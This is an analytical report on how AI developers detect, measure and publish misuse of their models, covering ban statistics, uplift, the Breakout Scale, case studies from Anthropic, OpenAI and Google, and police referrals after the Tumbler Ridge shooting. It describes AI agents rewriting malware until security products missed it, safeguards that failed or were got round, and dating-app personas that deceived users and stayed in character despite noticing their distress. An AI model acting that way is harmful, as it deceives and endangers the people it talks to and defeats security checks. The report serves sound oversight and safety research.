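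Guru and colleagues found that 33 per cent of accounts were medium risk or higher in the first half of the year, and 56 per cent in the second. They concluded that users were becoming more dangerous, but acknowledged that better detection may have contributed to the rise. The published data are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

The number of accounts a company bans depends both on how much misuse there is and on how much of it the company detects. In this invented example, misuse stays constant while detection improves:

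| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts used for crime | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share that the company detects | 5% | 10% |
| Accounts that the company bans | 500 | 1,000 |

The company's cases double although the number of criminals stays the same. It would also ban 1,000 accounts in the second year if misuse doubled to 20,000 accounts and detection stayed at 5 per cent. The company knows only the last row, so it cannot tell from its bans which happened.

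Changes in detection can alter the mix of cases a company finds as well as their number. Suppose that 2,000 low-risk and 1,000 higher-risk users are active in each half of a year. In the first half, the company catches 10 per cent of each group, or 200 and 100 people, so 33 per cent of its cases are higher risk. In the second half, it still catches 10 per cent of the low-risk group but now catches 25 per cent of the higher-risk group, or 200 and 250 people. The higher-risk share rises to 56 per cent even though the population has not changed. Anthropic reported the same two percentages.

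Despite this example, Anthropic's trend could still be real. The researchers also saw people shift towards work that implies they were already inside a network. Use of the model to find accounts within a victim's systems rose by 8.9 per cent, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6 per cent. This shift makes a real change more plausible, but the evidence comes from the same banned accounts, and a change in what the detectors looked for could also have produced it.

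Choosing accounts with plenty of detail also biases the sample, because someone who asked two questions and left is less likely to qualify than someone who spent weeks building software with the model. This may be one reason 80 per cent of the accounts in the study had misused Claude Code, since long coding sessions leave a fuller record. The study also treats each account as one actor, although a person can hold several accounts and a group can share one.

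Anthropic has since used the findings to expand its detection of techniques associated with high risk scores, so future bans will probably include more people who use those techniques, even if the number of people using them stays the same. The company also now blocks some prohibited cyber requests to its most capable models as they arrive, so some people may give up before they leave enough of a record to be included in a study like this one.

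A company could get closer to the true rate by having people review randomly chosen conversations, because a random sample does not depend on what the classifiers are built to detect. But if one conversation in 100,000 involved misuse, reviewers would need to read about 300,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. They would intrude on the privacy of many innocent users and could still overlook misuse that resembled ordinary work.

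### Judging uplift from real cases

Companies also try to measure how much harm an individual case did. In its September report, Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm a person caused with AI than they would have caused without it. It considers three aspects:

- **Speed** is how quickly the person could work. One intruder went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.
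- **Scale** is how much the person could attack at once. Another group broke into one software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers.
- **Depth** is how far the person could get into a target or a technical problem. A suspected Russian espionage group spent several days working out the design of a drone's vision system from stolen software.

None of these facts measures uplift by itself, because an expert might have done the same thing without AI. Unlike a trial before release, a real crime has no control group, so investigators have to estimate what the criminal would have managed without AI. Anthropic does this partly by comparing cases with the past. It judged that several of the campaigns would have required many skilled operators a year earlier.

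This comparison is a better measure of what AI in general contributed than of what Claude contributed. Anthropic notes that publicly available attack frameworks now reproduce much of the scaffolding from the 2025 espionage case. A criminal without access to Claude might have achieved nearly as much by combining such a framework with another model.

Anthropic also describes its published cases as the most notable and novel it has found, so they are probably not typical of misuse. They can show that high uplift is possible, but averaging them would overstate how much the model helps most criminals.

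### The Breakout Scale

For influence operations, OpenAI measures how far a message spreads. It uses a scale that Ben Nimmo, who later co-wrote the company's threat reports, published at the Brookings Institution. Outsiders can rarely tell whether propaganda has changed anyone's mind, particularly while a campaign is still under way. But a message has to reach people before it can persuade them, and investigators can trace its path from one community to another. Nimmo (2020), in *The Breakout Scale*, defined six categories:

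| Category | What qualifies | Nimmo's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The message stays in one community on one platform | A Polish Twitter campaign that posted 15,000 tweets in minutes and faded within hours |
| 2 | It reaches new communities on one platform, or appears on several without spreading | A pro-Chinese spam network that drew reactions only from its own accounts |
| 3 | It spreads through several communities on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before mainstream media covered it |
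| 4 | Mainstream media report it | A false story about Qatar's World Cup that Reuters briefly reported |
| 5 | A politician, celebrity or other prominent person amplifies it | The musician Roger Waters calling a Syrian rescue group fake |
| 6 | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | The 2016 hack of the US Democratic National Committee, after which senior staff resigned |

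A large following does not guarantee a high rating. One German-language operation's X account had more than 27,000 followers, but OpenAI placed the operation near the top of Category 2 because it found little authentic engagement. OpenAI rated the August 2026 think-tank campaign, which had some signs of a genuine audience, at the lower end of Category 3.

OpenAI gave its first Category 5 rating to the Russian operation in Latin America, which it named "Dark Clark". According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators claimed to have posed as an education authority in Lima in May 2026. They said they had told schools to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews.

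A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the story then reached the Polish press, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning entry to people who professed support for Bandera. The press coverage qualifies the operation for Category 4, and the politician's public response raises it to Category 5.

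Someone could also argue for Category 6, since Nimmo's definition leaves room for judgement and a school event is arguably a "concrete action". The politician's proposal alone would not be enough, because it is not yet a policy response.

News reports can confirm the event and the reaction to it, but the account of the forged message comes from the operators' internal reports. This weakens the evidence for the rating, because OpenAI warned that the operators had taken credit for other events they had nothing to do with. The rating also reflects the operation's greatest reach, so one successful episode can place a whole campaign in Category 5 even if most of its work went unnoticed.

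OpenAI rated a separate Iranian operation Category 4 for placing almost 100 articles under invented names, but Category 2 for its social media comments, which drew little engagement. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI had exposed 30 covert influence operations and found that those that got into real media also tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. The comparison is useful, but it covers only operations that OpenAI caught, and quieter ones may have escaped it.

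Nimmo cautioned that a message can spread widely without having much effect. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) takes a stricter view, arguing that only a change in behaviour from what would have happened otherwise can establish influence. The scale also works best for campaigns meant to go viral, according to *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*. An operation that quietly persuaded three officials could matter a great deal and still get a low rating.

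A high category also doesn't mean that AI made much difference. In most cases OpenAI did not see the Dark Clark operators using its models to create campaign material. They mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and much of the front organisation's published research came from local employees who apparently did not know who they were working for. The Iranian operators reached a lower category but used AI more directly, to polish articles and write pitches to editors. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation like this would have struggled much more to produce writing that legitimate outlets would publish.

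## What a public threat report contains

Threat reports describe a small number of cases in detail, whereas the study of 832 banned accounts gives many counts but describes almost no individual cases. A case study usually covers who the threat actor was, how sure the company is of that, what the person used the model for, what the model refused and what happened as a result. It may also describe the company's response, list indicators of compromise and say who else the company told, though few case studies cover all of this.

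Anthropic's September 2026 report illustrates each of these parts. Its cases date from December 2025 to August 2026 and fall into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities). Except in one distillation case, the people involved used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Fable and Mythos.

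Anthropic chose cases that "aren't typical misuse", so the number of cases in each area is a poor guide to how common that kind of misuse is. For example, the report describes nine influence operations and only one network in its section on scams and fraud, but this doesn't show that people use Claude for propaganda nine times as often as for fraud.

### Four cases from Anthropic's report

Anthropic gives each threat group a number with the prefix GTG, for "Generative Threat Group". GTG-20006, a Russian espionage group, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and defence companies. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

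The group used AI at every stage, from compiling lists of targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security products detected the group's malware, AI agents altered it until it was no longer detected. The human operators stepped in mainly to refine these workflows. Anthropic concluded that, at least in theory, a capable attacker can now change its tools faster than defenders can learn to detect them.

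GTG-50014 is Anthropic's label for several groups of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money not to leak it. These groups took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and reached airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. In another intrusion, they collected login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of the work.

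Anthropic keeps these findings separate from the criminals' own claims. For instance, it reports that the operators said they could remotely control electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, but it does not state this as fact.

**Research on a dangerous virus.** In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. It can lead to better vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. The application described the researchers as civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated even though its classifier had blocked every related exchange.

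The investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries Anthropic does not serve. Anthropic banned the accounts and informed government authorities and other AI companies. The platform's operator regained access within days, and Claude later helped edit write-ups of the chikungunya research. Anthropic did not name the institutions or countries because doing so could put the scientists at risk.

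GTG-87001, a weapons cell in northern Yemen, was working on a guided rocket and two missile programmes. One of the missiles had an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres. The cell used Claude in place of software engineers, with one copy writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests, but not all.

The cell test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, because within hours the operators asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic found no evidence that the operators had put a working weapon into service. It also found that they had already built simulation software that runs without Claude, so the ban could not end the programme.

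### Actor and attribution

Anthropic identifies the people responsible differently in each of these four cases. It links the Russian group to public reporting on a known hacking unit and calls the data thieves suspected affiliates of a collective. It gives the Yemeni cell's location but names no organisation, and it deliberately names nobody in the biological case.

In other cases Anthropic states a level of confidence. It has high confidence that an influence operation against the Muslim Brotherhood was linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates. It has medium confidence that a contractor for the Chinese government ran one surveillance operation, and low confidence that a contractor for Chinese state security ran another, which targeted Uyghurs in Syria. The company does not give probabilities for these levels, so readers cannot tell how often it expects a "medium" judgement to be wrong.

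Even when a developer identifies who carried out an operation, it often can't tell who ordered it. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news websites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency whose content changed political sides depending on the client, but it could not identify the clients. It also found that one person in Bangladesh had used 29 accounts to produce fake news in favour of the Awami League, but it found no proof that the party had directed or paid for the work.

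Users sometimes identify themselves. OpenAI's investigators found that people in a Cambodian scam network had asked ChatGPT for tax advice and given their occupation as "scammer".

### What the model did and what it refused

The uses Anthropic describes range from a person asking for help with a piece of software, as any programmer might, to groups of AI agents working for hours or days with little supervision. In between, the model runs commands inside a victim's network while a person chooses each target.

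Much of the misuse described in threat reports is clerical. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who used ChatGPT to extract usernames and format data for worksheets. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to write employment contracts for a pro-Russian radio station and to score its staff's articles. These details show where a model saves a criminal organisation time.

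Anthropic also reports some refusals. Claude would not help the same operator name real people as militants, an accusation that could have led security forces to act against them. The operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. In another case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian developer, but Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards worked less well when a request's purpose was less obvious. Reports rarely give such figures. Anthropic's accounts of the Russian spies and the ShinyHunters affiliates, for example, mention no refusals.

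Harm can still happen after a model refuses to help. ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the user later returned with status reports to edit. OpenAI inferred from the reports that the campaign had gone ahead without its model.

### Effects, response and who was told

The hardest part of a case for an AI company to establish is its real-world effects. Anthropic says it cannot see what happens to material from influence operations after it leaves its service. Its investigators therefore rely on public posts, other companies' data and news reports, and they rate each operation's reach on the Breakout Scale.

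The operators' own records can be misleading. A Turkish technology company used Claude to build a system for manipulating elections in Malaysia, with about a thousand fake accounts. Its dashboard showed millions of views and likes for one politician's account. Anthropic reported these figures but warned that it could not verify them, and put the operation in Category 2 because nothing indicated that the material had reached real communities.

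Besides its usual bans, Anthropic introduced classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development, partly because of what it had learned from the weapons cases.

Anthropic published web domains, network addresses and app names as indicators of compromise for several hacking and fraud cases. It gave some details about one network of dating apps directly to Apple and Google, whose app stores had distributed the apps.

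Companies are usually vague about whom they told. Anthropic typically says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", so readers cannot tell whether it did so in a particular case. It was more specific about the ShinyHunters affiliates, saying it had worked with government authorities, industry partners and victims.

### How OpenAI and Google present their cases

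OpenAI arranged its February 2026 case studies under four headings: actor, behaviour, completions (what the model produced) and impact. This makes it easier to separate ChatGPT's contribution from everything else the criminals did.

In a case OpenAI named "Date Bait", a network very likely based in Cambodia ran a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia. Advertisements led them to an AI chatbot that posed as a receptionist. Human operators using ChatGPT then pressed them for increasingly large payments. OpenAI first described the network as "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month". In its discussion of impact, it wrote more cautiously that the scammers may have been in contact with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify either claim because both came from the scammers' own messages.

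A second Cambodian network, "False Witness", targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. The scammers invented at least six law firms, impersonated the FBI's internet crime centre and offered to recover the lost money for a fee. They used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages. Outside evidence for this case is stronger than for most, because the FBI and at least one impersonated law firm had issued public alerts about the scam.

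The single-case reports that followed use slightly different headings. In July, OpenAI gave signs of human trafficking their own section in its account of the Cambodian scam centre. In August, it described the Russian think tank's "AI activity" and "non-AI activity" under separate headings. The operators had used ChatGPT for social media posts, while the articles and country reports on the think tank's website came from elsewhere. Without the second heading, a reader might have thought that the operators used ChatGPT to create the whole think tank.

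Google's reports are organised by technique more than by case. Its May 2026 report described a criminal group's attack on a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about. Google had high confidence that an AI model had helped the group find and exploit the flaw, because the attack code had features typical of AI-written programs. It did not believe the model was Gemini. Google informed the maker and said the discovery may have prevented a mass attack.

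However, Google could see only the finished code, and had no record of what the criminals had asked the model or how much it had contributed. Google's latest report, from November 2026, focuses on groups that use several AI agents together.

The table compares the cases discussed here.

| | Anthropic, September 2026 | OpenAI, February to August 2026 | Google, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Its own labels, sometimes with a named organisation | Usually a likely country and a nickname for the operation | Often the security industry's names for known groups |
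| Confidence in attribution | Low, medium or high in some cases | Mostly "likely" or "very likely" | Stated for some judgements |
| Use of the model | Described by stage of the operation | Separated from the actor's other behaviour | Described by technique, across many groups |
| Refusals | Given in some cases, missing from the two hacking cases | Given occasionally | Not given |
| Real-world effect | Data stolen, people contacted or Breakout category | Scammers' unverified figures or Breakout category | Attacks and malicious software found in use or in preparation |
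| Response | Bans and better detection, with some failures admitted | Bans and steps to prevent return | Disabled accounts and other assets |
| Indicators | Published for several hacking and fraud cases | Some fake brands and websites; others shared privately | Names and descriptions of malicious software |
| Who was told | Broad categories, with victims mentioned in at least one case | Industry partners and authorities, in general terms | The software's maker, in the zero-day case |
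| Time from first misuse to ban | Occasionally possible to estimate | Not given | Not given |

### How the companies' overall claim has changed

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that threat actors were adding AI to their existing methods "rather than building new workflows around AI". Its examples included a hacking operation and a Cambodian scam network that wanted to work more efficiently and make fewer mistakes.

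A month later, Google announced "a new operational phase of AI abuse". It said attackers had gone beyond saving time and were using malicious software that used AI to change its behaviour while it ran. In February 2026, however, Google again emphasised how AI made attackers more productive, this time in researching targets, deceiving people and developing malicious software. Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, summarised Google's September report as finding that both criminals and state-backed groups increasingly use AI to automate and scale their attacks.

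Anthropic made the strongest claim, also in September 2026. In most of the cyber operations it described, AI carried out or coordinated the attack. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Anthropic added that attackers in every class it investigated were now using a method it had first reported in November 2025, in a disputed account of a Chinese espionage campaign.

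The companies' accounts of AI's role differed at both the start and the end of the period these statements cover, although the statements, read in date order, suggest that AI went from assisting with operations to carrying them out in less than a year. Anthropic's August 2025 report, published before OpenAI's October one, described a criminal who had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to carry out much of a data theft and extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations. In August 2026, two weeks before Anthropic's 2026 report, OpenAI described AI as "a supporting tool" in the Russian think-tank campaign.

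Part of the gap comes from the different kinds of misuse the companies describe. Anthropic based its claim about autonomy on hacking, where a model can run a command, check whether it worked and try again. OpenAI's 2026 cases mainly concern scams and propaganda, whose success depends on how people react. OpenAI found that some AI-written posts in one Russian operation received tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch received almost none. It attributed the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them.

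Anthropic's findings on propaganda are similar to OpenAI's. Anthropic reports that several operators added Claude to an editing process that people were already running. In Kenya, one operator had already chosen the political messages before asking Claude to turn them into batches of 50 posts. The dating-app network that Anthropic describes is an important exception, because Claude held conversations without a person directing each one.

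Case selection probably explains most of the remaining gap. Anthropic looked for notable and novel activity, so "most operations" in its report means most of the operations it chose to include. Google's report from May suggests what ordinary misuse looks like. Although it warned of AI use on an "industrial scale", it also found that attackers, like other users, most often use language models for research and troubleshooting.

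Companies choose which cases to publish, but even an atypical case can show what AI is able to do. In one case, AI agents reportedly did nearly all the work of collecting tokens for 40 companies in 34 hours. Google also saw a suspected Chinese group use AI agents to look for weaknesses at a Japanese technology firm. The reports are good evidence that AI can now run much of an intrusion and that several unrelated groups use it that way. They do not establish that most criminals do, or that the share is growing as fast as the companies' headlines suggest.

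More autonomy does not necessarily mean more harm. Anthropic notes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins it reported. None of the attacks relied on an entirely new technique, and the main change was in cost.

### What is usually missing

Threat reports rarely include enough information for readers to work out what share of misuse their cases represent. OpenAI has estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it to commit them, but it did not give totals with that estimate. A ratio of three to one could mean 3,000 uses against 1,000, or 3 million against 1 million. The ratio also depends on how many of the scammers' uses OpenAI detects. If it missed half of them, the true ratio would be 1.5 to one.

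Anthropic came closer to a useful total in its biology section. It reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have had harmful uses. Readers can therefore see that the five published cases are not a fair sample of what such institutions do with Claude.

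**Failed detections.** Anthropic is fairly open about safeguards that failed in cases it eventually found. In one Chinese surveillance operation, Claude complied over many sessions and nothing stopped it. Outside tips give some evidence of operations the company missed. Of Anthropic's nine influence cases, seven came from its own investigations and two from tips, one by the research project All Eyes on Wagner and one by OpenAI.

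Companies could use such tips to estimate how many operations they miss. Suppose a company finds 70 operations and outside researchers independently find 20, of which 10 are the same. The company has caught half of the researchers' cases, so it may have caught about half of all cases, which would make the total roughly 140. The estimate would be too low if both tend to notice the same conspicuous operations. Readers cannot make even this rough calculation because the reports do not include the number of operations that both the company and outsiders found.

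**Time from first misuse to ban.** A commenter on security expert Schneier's blog post *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams* (2026) asked how long the Cambodian network had used ChatGPT before OpenAI shut it down. OpenAI's report doesn't include this, and dates the ban only to "earlier this year". A ban after two days prevents far more harm than one after six months, but both appear in a threat report as successful disruptions.

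Readers can sometimes work out the minimum time an operation ran before the developer banned it. The French agency's fake news sites were publishing nearly identical articles on 11 September 2025, and Anthropic's report covers only operations it disrupted from December onwards. The network therefore seems to have run for at least 11 weeks before the ban. Anthropic says it acted early, before the sites had built a real audience, but by then they had published at least 8,913 articles.

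**Harm to victims.** Companies can count messages more easily than they can measure what victims lost. Over two weeks in April 2026, the dating-app network used more than 4,700 AI personas to talk to at least 25,000 people, while advertising its service as fully human. Users had to pay to keep chatting. Anthropic counted about 2.36 million messages but did not estimate how much people spent.

Some users told the personas about serious illness or acute distress. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, the model's reasoning identified the harm, but its replies stayed in character. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with Apple, Google and other AI companies. It does not say whether anyone told the users that they had been talking to an AI model.

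## Deciding whether to tell the police about a user

When a user seems to be planning violence, the company may have only days to act, and the police need a name. Threat reports usually appear weeks or months after the misuse and rarely name the people responsible. To decide whether to tell the police, the company has to judge from a chat log whether someone who wrote about killing people means it, is writing a story or is just angry. Reporting a user and not reporting one can both go badly. OpenAI banned a user without telling the police, and that user later carried out a mass killing. In South Korea, police went to a man's home after Anthropic reported a threat he had apparently made as a joke.

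### From a flag to a referral

On 28 April 2026 OpenAI described how it makes this decision in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026):

1. Automated systems look for signs of a violation in what users write and how they behave. They include classifiers, reasoning models and lists of known harmful material.
2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged exchange along with the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour. The reviewer may dismiss the flag or escalate the case, and if the user has broken the rules badly enough, OpenAI bans the account.
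3. In a small number of cases, staff investigate further and assess the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.
4. If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

A company can ban a user for what they have already written, but to decide on a referral, which means telling the police about a user on its own initiative, it has to predict what the user will do next. It can therefore be sure enough to close an account without being sure enough to call the police. A banned user can also appeal and get the account back, whereas the company cannot take back what it has told the police. OpenAI tells only the user about most bans, including those for violence.

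### What US law permits and requires

US federal law generally lets companies decide whether to report a user who seems to be planning violence. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 normally bars online services from disclosing the contents of users' communications, but it lets them do so to the authorities if they believe in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires it. This may be one reason OpenAI's threshold includes the word "imminent", since a danger many months away is harder to call an emergency.

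The police can also request a user's data before the developer reports anything. Under its policy, OpenAI (2026) requires a warrant or equivalent before it discloses what a US user wrote, and at least a subpoena or similar order for details such as a name or email address. It may waive these requirements in an emergency, but the police must explain why they have no time to obtain an order.

Whether the Act covers chatbots is unsettled. On 3 December 2026, a federal judge in California found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applied to ChatGPT, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The ruling concerned whether to keep court documents secret, so it did not settle the question for referrals to police. If the Act does not apply, it does not restrict what a company may volunteer, and the company's own privacy policy matters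 more.

Child sexual abuse material is different because companies must report it whether or not they believe anyone is about to be hurt. *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* explains that the law requires them to report apparent child exploitation to the CyberTipline. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US non-profit, runs this service, reviews the reports and forwards them to the police.

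These rules produce very different statistics. Child-safety reports go to one recipient under one legal duty, so companies can count them easily. OpenAI sent NCMEC 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025 and 126,597 in the first half of 2026, an increase of 69 per cent. OpenAI notes that it may send several reports about the same user or image, and its totals include follow-up reports on serious cases, so neither figure is a number of offenders. As with banned accounts, better detection can also raise the count.

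OpenAI separately counts the requests it receives from governments:

| Type of request | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account details, such as a name or payment record | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| Content, such as messages and files | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | 1 | 10 | 28 |

The 2026 figures come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, and the earlier ones from its half-yearly reports. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 content requests but only one of ten emergency requests. It did not explain why it disclosed data in response to so few emergency requests. The police may have failed to show that the data would prevent harm, or OpenAI may have held nothing relevant.

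The authorities made the 28 emergency requests to OpenAI, so the figure doesn't show how many dangerous users OpenAI reported. OpenAI's own reports to the police are called referrals, and none of these counts includes referrals for violence.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged conversations involving gun violence on the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. Staff reviewed the account and banned it, but decided not to tell the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, later wrote that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning that met our threshold".

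Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, but it missed this one.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. After the shooting, OpenAI told the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) about the banned account. It found the second account only once her name was public, and told the RCMP about that one too.

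Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa later that month. He and three other ministers came out of the meeting "disappointed", according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. Two days later, on 26 February, O'Leary sent Solomon a letter committing OpenAI to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, get better at recognising banned users who return, and periodically review the thresholds of its automated systems.

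O'Leary also disclosed that OpenAI had changed its referral criteria "several months ago". Staff could now treat a user as an imminent risk even if the conversations did not mention a target, a means and a time. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025 under the new criteria.

If OpenAI relaxed its criteria several months before 26 February, it probably did so before the shooting. It could then have applied the new criteria to accounts it had recently banned for violence, but O'Leary did not mention any such review in the letter. Global News asked OpenAI exactly when it had made the changes and reported no answer.

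British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the commitments "cold comfort". He said AI companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds" and asked for a national minimum for all of them. In the spring, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

The April policy statement repeated the more flexible criteria from O'Leary's letter. In an earlier statement, quoted by Futurism, OpenAI wrote that it "may refer" a case involving an "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". The April version is firmer, because OpenAI now writes that it notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk.

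Both versions keep the word "imminent", although OpenAI flagged Van Rootselaar's account almost eight months before she killed anyone. If OpenAI would report that account today, either it must interpret the word broadly or the conversations must have suggested that an attack was closer than it was. The published wording does not make clear which kinds of conversation OpenAI now reports.

### What the plaintiffs allege and how OpenAI answers

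OpenAI has acknowledged that it flagged, reviewed and banned the shooter's account, decided not to refer it to the police, and missed a second account. The court cases concern what OpenAI's staff believed in June 2025, what ChatGPT told the shooter, and whether the company had a duty to warn anyone.

At the start of September 2026, witnesses to the shooting announced 30 new lawsuits, and Eby blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation (Winnipeg Free Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). On 21 September, British Columbia announced that it had filed its own suit in the federal court in San Francisco. The province's main allegation is that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the RCMP and the company's leaders refused (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). The province claims that "one telephone call to the RCMP could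 have prevented the tragedy".

Other plaintiffs say that two employees who reviewed the account considered the threat credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. No court has tested these allegations, but whether they are true affects what a company would need to fix. If they are, the reviewers identified the danger and OpenAI's management set their warning aside. Otherwise, the reviewers saw too little to act on, and the fault lies in the criteria or in how staff applied them.

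It is also uncertain whether a call would have prevented the killings. The police would have received a report about violent conversations nearly eight months before the attack. They might have visited the home, looked for weapons or found nothing they could act on. The province has to show what the police would probably have done, and it can't do that with chat logs.

OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. The plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California. In November the company asked the judge to dismiss all 41 lawsuits. At this stage a court decides only whether the plaintiffs would have a case if their allegations were true.

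OpenAI's main defence is that it had no legal duty to warn. American law does not usually make people liable for failing to prevent a stranger's crime, but it makes exceptions for certain relationships. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, relied on one of these exceptions, citing a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. He argued that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI's lawyers answered that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

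The comparison is weak in that a therapist knows the patient, is professionally trained to assess danger and usually sees very few people, whereas OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users. It is stronger in that the therapist has a duty because a person in distress has confided something nobody else knows, and OpenAI's reviewers were in that position once they had read the account.

OpenAI also argues that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots as it covers books and video games. That defence applies mostly to what ChatGPT wrote to the shooter, and less to the complaint that the company stayed silent.

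What ChatGPT wrote is in dispute. Mother Jones magazine, citing unnamed sources, reported that ChatGPT had praised an ammunition device the shooter had made. In a filing on 7 December, OpenAI accused the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. It said ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

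These numbers help OpenAI answer the claim that its model assisted her. They help less on whether to refer her to the police, because 1,800 refusals gave the company many chances to notice a problem. Much depends on how many of the refusals came before the ban and how many occurred on the account OpenAI missed.

The logs may settle some of this. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep all of them sealed and set their release for 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives.

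In another California case, a woman is suing OpenAI over a man who stalked her. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports her claim that the company deactivated his account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. A human safety team reviewed the account the next day, and the chat logs named specific people he was targeting. She alleges that OpenAI warned none of them. Unlike the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, she is asking why the company did not tell the possible victims, whom a police referral might not reach.

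### Anthropic's referrals

Anthropic has drawn attention for reporting users whom others might have ignored. Four cases from the second half of 2026 are public:

| User's message | Threat | Police response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 July | To bomb Anthropic's San Francisco office that afternoon | Anthropic filed a report the next day | Unclear whether police arrested anyone |
| A Friday in August | To shoot Anthropic's chief executive | Anthropic notified police the following Tuesday | No arrest or charge by 4 September |
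| 26 September | To "shoot up" a sheriff's office in Florida | Deputies arrested the user at home | Felony charge on 30 September |
| 24 November | To blow up Anthropic's headquarters | South Korean police visited on 2 December | Nothing found and case closed |

*Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the August case, based on reporting by the San Francisco Standard. The user wrote that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic banned the user and called the referral "our safeguards process working as intended". The user told the newspaper he had been joking.

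The day after her threat, the Florida user wrote that she had got a new gun. Anthropic's monitoring flagged the messages and a human review team reported them, according to the arrest report described in *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026). The woman later said she used AI like a "diary". Prosecutors charged her under a Florida law against written threats of a mass shooting or terrorism, so the charge does not establish that she meant to carry out the threat.

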